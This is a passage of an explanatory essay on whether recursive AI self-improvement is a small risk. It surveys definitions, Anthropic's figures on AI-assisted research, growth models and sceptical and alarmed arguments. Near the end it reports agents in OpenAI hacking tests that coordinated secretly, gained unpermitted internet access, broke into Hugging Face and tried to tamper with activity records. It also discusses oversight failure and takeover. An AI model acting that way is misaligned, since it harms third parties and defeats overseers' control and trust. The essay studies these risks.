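# Is recursive self-improvement of AI a small risk, and what would justify trusting its developers?

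## What recursive self-improvement is and what a small risk would mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then does the same. The idea was theoretical for more than half a century, until AI models became useful programmers and research assistants. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and ChatGPT models, now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones, and that RSI is the whole business of a start-up called Recursive. Some researchers expect a faster version of ordinary engineering, which developers will handle responsibly, while others expect people to lose control of the result, possibly for good.

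The argument goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability that would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

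Good's inference rests mostly on his definition. A machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines, and there is no need to dispute that. But the inference doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and it assumes the machine would be docile.

Present systems also don't fit Good's starting point. They are better than people at some parts of AI design and worse at others, so the process can begin piecemeal, which makes it unclear what counts as RSI. Conitzer encountered this problem in October 2026 at a meeting organised by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit. His working group had to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable, but its members soon found that they meant different things by the term. It was unclear, for example, whether it applies if people still do some of the steps, or if they only supply hardware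 and approve proposals while the AI does everything else.

In AI-assisted research, AI speeds up the development of new AI while people set the goals and make the main decisions. In a closed loop, AI plans and carries out the development of its successor with little or no human involvement. The policy analyst Dean Ball calls these weak and strong recursion, and his argument that the risk is small relies on the distinction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for the closed loop, so it can say that RSI has not arrived while describing a great deal of AI-assisted research. People who disagree about whether RSI has begun are often applying different definitions to the same facts.

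### One development cycle

Making a new model involves gathering data, writing code, running experiments, training, evaluation and release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that outside evidence about AI's part in this work comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures below are mainly Anthropic's and deserve the same caution as any company's account of its own product.

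AI models now produce some of the data used to train models. They write solutions to problems, score them, and train on the better ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that such self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. In most of this work, people still audit the outcomes and decide what is worth checking.

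Coding is the work that AI has taken over most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers set the goal and review the result, but they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. So an automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public site.

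How well AI does in experiments depends a lot on who picks the question. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The multiple depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison with the researcher is more informative. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal) studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of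 production size.

Claude's judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that Claude often spots mistakes but seldom improves on good decisions.

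Training requires long stretches of supervision, which include watching runs, catching faults and keeping the computers busy. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the live system. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would take a person two or three days. At OpenAI, according to an employee whom Scribner cites, AI systems now largely run the training of experimental models under human direction. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and found capabilities improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But it also concluded that AI cannot make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly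 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

AI is also used to grade a good deal of AI work. A Claude model is used to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that automated monitors at Anthropic select roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. People still choose the tests and have the final say on what the results mean.

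Humans still make the release decisions. On Anthropic's scale, full autonomy would include an AI finding a problem, building and testing a solution, and deploying it without human involvement. The company says none of its measured research work has reached that level.

That scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works alone). The tasks fall into six groups, which Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. By Anthropic's count, Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from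 its July work records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had another Claude model assign the levels. The result is weak evidence because Claude models rated Claude's own share of the work. But The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR, which had access to internal data and staff, also found people in control and AI mostly assisting, with "some signs" that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

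In late 2026, AI assists human researchers, whose role is shrinking towards deciding what to work on and approving the results. That approval can become a formality. Conitzer compares it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. The judge is free to overrule the program but may never do so. If reviewers no longer understand a proposal and approve it because an AI argues that it is safe, the loop is in effect closed, even though a person still formally approves each proposal.

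### Better answers, better systems, better ways of improving

Self-improvement varies in how much of the work AI does and in what that work changes. Two surveys from 2026 help clarify the second point, because "self-improvement" covers very different things in the technical literature.

A model can improve an answer by drafting, criticising and revising it, without changing itself. However, Chen and colleagues report that without outside feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

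A model can also make lasting improvements to a system. It may train on data it has generated, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Or it may rewrite its harness, which consists of the instructions, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent.

Improving the process that improves systems goes a level deeper. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, put it formally. A learning system *A* turns experience *E* into a policy *h*:

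*h* = *A*(*B*, *E*)

Here *B* is the inductive bias, the set of preferences by which the system chooses among policies that fit its experience equally well. Designers of conventional systems usually fix *B* in advance. Under this definition of RSI, the system improves *B* by itself and also revises *U*, the function that updates *B*. In each round, the system diagnoses a limitation, proposes changes, evaluates them, and implements the accepted ones. The process is recursive because the system applies these four steps to *U*. In one research system, Hyperagents, a "meta-agent" can edit both the agent that performs a task and its own procedure for making such edits.

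Gains build up differently at each level. A better answer does not improve the next one. A better system speeds up later rounds only if it is better at AI research. A better procedure can increase the gains from every round that uses it.

Pu and colleagues define RSI by what the system changes and allow for human approval, whereas Anthropic defines it by who is in charge and excludes such approval. A process can meet one definition without meeting the other, so Chen and colleagues record both what the system changes and who is in charge. They distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal checks changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern bounded refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test, and people usually audit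 the results. Few concern open-ended RSI, in which the system also rewrites the criteria of improvement. However, the survey covers only what laboratories publish, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this hides the most advanced work. The fixed test matters for safety because people can check the system against it. If a system can revise its own test, its score may rise only because the test has changed.

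### What "small" could mean

Someone who calls the risk of RSI small may be making any of three claims.

Calling the risk small may mean that catastrophe is unlikely. Catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events, and a looser or stricter definition would change every number that follows.

Calling a risk small may be a claim about expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. By this measure, a less likely event can be a much larger risk. A 2% chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 160 million deaths, while a 13% chance of an event that kills one million has an expected toll of 130,000. A person who says "only 2%" about extinction has therefore not yet shown that the risk is small.

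Calling the risk small may also mean that the benefits outweigh the harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and novel cures among the possible gains from more advanced AI, and warns against slowing progress lightly. It adds that the trade-off would look very different if automated AI research brought serious risks. Someone could believe there is a 13% chance of catastrophe and still think the risk worth taking. But the fair comparison is with a slower route to the same technology. If that route would also deliver the cures, but a decade later, then the benefit of RSI is getting them a decade sooner.

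### Four steps to a probability

The probability claim is the easiest of these to break into parts. One way is to divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each conditional on those before it: the loop closes; progress then outruns people's ability to oversee it; the systems are misaligned (their aims differ from what their developers intend) or somebody misuses them; and catastrophe follows. The probability of the whole path is the product of the four steps' probabilities. Both cases in this table are invented.

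| Step, given the ones above it | Lower case | Higher case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop closes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Progress outruns oversight | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| The systems are misaligned or misused | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **Whole path** | **2%** | **about 13%** | **6.7** |

The estimates differ by no more than a factor of two at any step, but the totals differ nearly sevenfold. Two people could find each other's views reasonable at every step, yet one could call the total risk small and the other intolerable. The total also doesn't show why someone arrived at it. One person may say 2% because they think the loop will probably never close, and another because they think alignment will probably hold, so different evidence should change their minds.

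Multiplying probabilities like this can mislead in at least three ways, and the most likely is that people forget each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that we live in a fast world, where the figures in the higher case hold, or in a slow one, where they are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.4. The averages are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, exactly the lower case, and their product is 2%. But the forecaster's beliefs imply a risk of about 6.7%, half of the higher case's 13.4%, because catastrophe can happen only in the fast world, where every step is more likely. A closed loop is evidence of the fast world, so the estimates for the later steps should have been higher. Dependence between the steps could also lower the risk. If developers hand over the whole loop only after strong evidence of alignment, then a closed loop makes misalignment less likely.

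Four steps can also leave out whole paths to harm. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on periods of accelerated AI progress, lists societal disruption and concentration of power, along with misuse and loss of control, as risks that such a period could make much worse. Disruption can happen without a misaligned system or a malicious user. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats automated research as something that could amplify other dangers, including cyberattacks, and a forecaster might not count a resulting disaster as a risk from RSI.

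The omission that seems to me hardest to defend is the assumption that nothing bad happens unless the loop closes.

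## The case that the risk is small

People who call the risk small need not make that assumption, though some do. Some expect the loop never to close, others expect it to close but run slowly, and others expect progress to be fast but still manageable. Evidence against one of these views may not count against the others. If a company automated all of its AI research tomorrow, that would refute the view that the loop will never close, but progress might still turn out to be slow or manageable.

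### Why the loop might not close

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against Good's idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He criticized the notion of a "seed AI", a system slightly better than people at general problem-solving that would design better systems and soon far surpass people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

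Chollet's first premise is that intelligence is always specialised: human intelligence is suited to human life, just as an octopus's is suited to the life of an octopus. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. If intelligence is always specialised, there is no general ability that a machine could keep increasing.

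But the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns at all, where nothing learned from the past would help. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a rule that always predicts 73% does better at first than Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule catches up within a couple of hundred flips, and it can also adapt to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. It is therefore the more general method in any world with regularities, such as ours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected to the essay's use of the theorem, although he found some of its other critiques valuable.

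In 2017, Chollet could point out that each AI system did one narrow task, such as playing Go or sorting images. By 2026, the same Claude models were writing code, proposing experiments and diagnosing failing training runs. Their skills are uneven, but specialisation is no longer a good reason to think that one system couldn't do most of the tasks in AI research.

Chollet also holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools. He argues that exceptionally clever people don't gain exceptional power over the world, so a superhuman brain placed in our environment wouldn't either. MIRI replies that people vary too little to support this. Nobody has a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster, and nobody would infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans can't reach the Moon. Language models also learn from much of what people have written,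 so they begin with a good part of the culture that a lone brain would lack.

Chollet's claim that only civilisation as a whole can build superhuman AI bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. He asks whether such an AI could build something greater than itself, and answers, "No, no more than any of us can." Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had learned. That rules out any general law that one system can't outdo a civilisation. But every game of Go has a winner, which gives the program a perfect test of success, and AI research has no such test. No AI is known to have designed a better successor on its own, so Chollet's claim remains untested.

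The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bases much of his scepticism on that difference. Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio accepts that the gains in code and mathematics are real, but he sees no reason to infer that models are also getting better at the parts of research that no program can check.

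He then asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. For Salvaggio, this means that self-improvement is only as good as the signal used for each task, and something still has to produce and change these signals. If people do that, the loop hasn't closed. If the system does it, the signals have to be good at every level, which he says current models can't manage. He expects something like the feedback from a microphone placed in front of its own speaker, because many copies of one model will tend to converge on the same ideas. Chen and colleagues also list loss of diversity among the typical failures of self-improving systems.

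His main evidence is a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The study covered only two papers, so it is better evidence of a current weakness than of a lasting limit.

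Anthropic had already argued that AI research needs less of this judgement than people assume. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Judgement may also improve like any other skill. Anthropic tested its models on moments just before a researcher took a detour. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Salvaggio could reply that the loop is open as long as people choose the direction, even if they do little of the work. He has a good case against expecting the loop to close soon but a much weaker one that it never will.

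### Why it might close but run slowly

Chollet has a second argument, which would apply even if the loop closed. In the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* (AI Podcast Clips), he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He says that processes such as robots building better robots, or money making more money, tend to grow linearly or level off. In his view, science has progressed linearly even though the resources spent on it have grown exponentially.

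MIRI replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because experiments would still need computing power. Nobody has measured this, but his guess illustrates that a severe bottleneck can still leave room for a very large acceleration.

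The philosopher David Thorstad develops the case for slow growth in more detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis he rejects is that AI systems will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, causing a fundamental break in human history. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the accelerating growth that is supposed to follow.

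That growth would have to be extreme. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad's first premise is that a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence. Past growth isn't enough evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, a model with the same kind of curve predicted an infinite human population by 2026.

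Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. He says AIs doing research would face the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem, regardless of who works on it.

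The argument also assumes that slow steps and hardware will limit self-improvement as a whole. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up enormously and the rest doesn't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware is harder to improve now that transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.

His last premise is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

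AI companies have now tested some of these premises and found that bottlenecks do appear. Besides the shortage of human code reviewers, Anthropic reports that its staff have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. But the company responded to the reviewer shortage with an AI reviewer, so AI can also ease a bottleneck it creates.

It is less clear whether ideas for improving AI are getting harder to find. METR was confident that more computing power for training didn't explain the doubled pace of progress it found at Anthropic. But Dean Ball notes in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the leading companies also use far more computing power to run models, which do much of the coding, experiment design and data generation. If progress and resources both grow, each unit of research may still be achieving less.

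The last premise has held up worst. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Anthropic reports that it rose from about four minutes for a model from March 2024 to 12 hours for one released about two years later, a 180-fold increase. Task length is an imperfect measure of intelligence, and these are software tasks, but the growth is far from linear.

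The reasoning also has a gap. Thorstad infers that if intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. That holds if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, but not if it rises with the square root. In that case, doubling computing power every year raises intelligence by about 41% a year, which is exponential growth.

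Bostrom's argument for faster growth starts from a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent on improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of the next improvement. If design effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If improvements also get easier as intelligence rises, intelligence grows faster still, as in the 18-month model. To support the assumption that improvements get easier, Bostrom supposes that capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that chipmakers needed eighteen times the research effort to keep Moore's law going, so improvements were getting harder. He is right about the hardware record, but it doesn't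 show how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

Even if he is right about that too, slow growth would not make the risk small. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, comments that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion.

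Thorstad answers that without an explosion, people who predict an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential) have more to prove. They must explain how one AI system would come to dominate when rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, and how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking and social influence, would be enough to cause a catastrophe on that scale. He adds that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. It is fair to demand these explanations from people who predict extinction. But a nuclear war would still cause mass death, and anyone who calls the risk of RSI small has to consider disasters of that size too.

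### Why fast progress might be manageable

Ball, who works at OpenAI but is giving his own views, thinks AI capabilities could soon rise faster than ever, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He argues that most technologies help to make more of themselves, and that AI-assisted research is another example. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more and stronger iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write better software.

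A closed loop would be new, but Ball sees almost no evidence of one. METR's finding was about progress on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, working towards goals that managers and executives have set.

Ball expects AI-assisted research to make leading systems more dangerous in areas such as cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. He therefore wants the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer), disclose worrying incidents and undergo safety audits. But the same abilities could produce new medicines and materials. Safety work also depends on them, since every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its security and study how its models work. Ball thinks making AI safe would be much harder without these tools, and perhaps impossible.

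In MIRI's reply to Chollet's 2017 version of the historical comparison, Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and that some loops run much faster than others. Iron also has no aims, so a blade made from poor iron may be weak, but it will not behave well only during inspection. Ball can answer that he asks for evaluators and audits because AI may move fast. That is a reasonable position, but it means that the precedents do little to show that the risk is small, and the case depends mostly on the oversight.

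Ball also concedes in Hyperdimensional that it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, however useful this might be. He writes that people should remain in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws and norms to ensure this worldwide. So he and many of the people he criticises agree that such a closed loop would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether AI-assisted research can continue without becoming one.

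A company could hand over the design of its next model to AI systems without anyone ever deciding to, through a series of delegations that each differ too little from the last to be noticed. Ball himself predicted in FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. If a company had 5,000 employees and 200,000 agents, each employee would have forty agents to direct and would probably approve a good deal of work without understanding it.

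Something like this has already begun. Anthropic expects its engineers to switch entirely from writing code to reviewing it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." People might still approve every important decision, but only as a formality, as Conitzer warned.

Competition and convenience both favour delegating more to AI. In *AI #197* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses proposals to keep people in charge after superintelligence arrives. He expects very strong forces to push towards a handover and writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." The same applies to Ball's concession, since people can oppose a closed loop and still drift into one.

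Ball's best reply is that he asks for practical control, which human approval without scrutiny would not satisfy, and that embedded evaluators could watch for a gradual shift from assistance to a closed loop. They could, for example, record how often reviewers reject an AI's proposals, or plant faulty proposals to see whether anyone catches them. But then his distinction between the two protects people only where someone makes such checks and the company has to stop delegating when the results are bad.

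Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason to expect that people will cope. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and about as gradually. Narayanan gave a recent version of the argument in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). First, models become more capable. Companies then build products from them, early users try these out, and finally organisations and laws adapt, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from simply swapping their steam engines for electric generators, and they took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory.

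Narayanan also offers evidence that capability alone isn't enough for widespread use. His team tested models that three leading companies released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes giving consistent results and avoiding irreversible mistakes, and businesses can't safely automate important work with a system that fails unpredictably.

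He has become more cautious about RSI. O'Reilly reported in 2025 that he and Kapoor did not expect it to be an exception to the usual slow pattern. In the keynote, he said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that RSI might cause. So we can no longer judge whether RSI would be safe from the slow spread of earlier technologies alone.

Narayanan has separate reasons for not worrying about recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company that announces RSI might only have automated the trial and error of tuning a model, which is very different from replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. RSI also wouldn't automatically produce superintelligence. Even if an AI developed cures for diseases, they would still need clinical trials, which often take 10–15 years and thousands of patients.

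Some harms could occur before businesses reorganise around AI. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, cyber defence is now limited by how fast flaws can be fixed, rather than how fast they can be found. An attacker with a similar model would benefit if businesses were slow to repair their software.

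In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that bottlenecks delay AI's bad effects as well as its good ones. He added that this is especially true when people want to integrate AI into the economy, which an attacker doesn't want to do. His view is therefore much more reassuring about sudden mass unemployment than about sabotage or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

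Anthropic also expects slow processes to matter, even if AI models come to build their own successors. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election sooner than a constitution allows. For most people, such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change, "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute". Anthropic doesn't conclude from this that the risk is small, and warns that in the same future, rare faults in the models' behaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control of them. Slow institutions would give people longer to adapt to new products and new kinds of work. But they would also delay a country's response to a dangerous laboratory, which would depend on elections and legislation.

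## The case that the risk is large

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the risk is large because elections and legislation, already slow, would fall further behind if AI progress sped up tenfold. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They give no probability of catastrophe, but think an intelligence explosion is plausible and dangerous enough that governments should prepare before one begins.

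### How AI research could speed up

The paper is mainly about improvements in software, which includes training methods, data and code. New chips take years to design and make, but a company can put a better model to work on AI research almost as soon as it has one.

A developer could also run many copies of an expert-level AI. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), and in one benchmark models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues calculate from these figures that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all the computing power it uses to run models to research, leaving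 none for customers.

Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and use up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues represent this with a model from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra labour brings more progress, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

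The paper relies on an analysis of past progress by Ho and Whitfill, who estimate that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With their average values (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months at the present rate, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. About 17 months after full automation, progress would be ten times faster than today.

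That result calls for caution. By then the software would be more than 350 times better than at the start, and the same series reaches infinity at about 19 months, much as Bostrom's model does at 18. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the limit and that economists have checked them only against growth of a few per cent a year. Two of the three estimates of *r* have 90% intervals that extend below 1. Computing power was also growing fast in the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low.

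Experiments may be the most serious bottleneck. If they have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say settling this needs more data.

They are more confident about automation itself. They expect much more of it within a few years and say full automation in that time is a possibility to take seriously. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. They also say AI does not yet contribute enough to trigger an explosion.

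John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave a calmer account in the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Like Ball, he sees AI-assisted research as nothing new, and he said that attempts to have models train better models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Conitzer had a similar experience when he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The system did so without help, but the result was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. He concluded that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but this doesn't establish that it can find radically new ideas.

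### Dangerous abilities before defences

Faster AI research would bring forward the means of both attack and defence, but defence often involves more physical work. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Suppose an attacker starts designing a pathogen at the same time as a defender starts designing a vaccine. Each design takes ten months, and making and delivering the vaccine takes another ten, so the population is exposed for ten months. If AI makes design ten times faster, both designs are ready after one month, but the population is still exposed for ten months, and an attacker could produce new designs ten times as often.

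The order of advances also matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before its developer has safeguards against misuse. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, who co-wrote the paper, told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks emerge. In an intelligence explosion, AI would advance fastest during that period.

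Sceptics can reply that attackers face bottlenecks too, since they have to obtain materials and test new weapons. Chan and colleagues grant that, for such reasons, even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. They add that AI might far surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them at everything, which would give society a warning. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

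This is a good reply about weapons that need years of laboratory work, but it's weaker for cyberattacks because many organisations are slow to fix their software.

### Losing the ability to check the work

A person checking AI research needs enough time to examine it and enough skill to understand it. Faster progress reduces the time, and automation can reduce the skill, because people who no longer do the research lose practice and the chance to notice problems along the way. Clark described the difficulty to CNN as one of managing "fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*).

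Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, expects that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. Developers would then need AI to measure and review other AI that might hide what it was doing, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

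A failure of this kind has already happened without a closed loop. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and gained internet access without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information, and tried to tamper with records of their activity.

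Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compare this to how an attempted AI takeover might unfold. They say the main differences are that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano fears that people might not recover from a similar incident with a much more capable model.

Whether an AI that cheats on a test would go on to take over is open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's alarm, lists several ways this could end better in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The AI might stop seeking control once it has its reward, or it might hold back because of the risks. People might also notice in time to reverse the damage.

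Sceptics such as Ball expect AI to help with oversight too. Chan and colleagues agree that it could speed up safety research, but they say nobody yet knows how to use AI for oversight reliably and that recent models have become harder to oversee. An AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it reviews. If both learned to prefer work that merely looks correct, more reviews would make people more confident without making the AI much safer.

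### A flawed system shapes its successors

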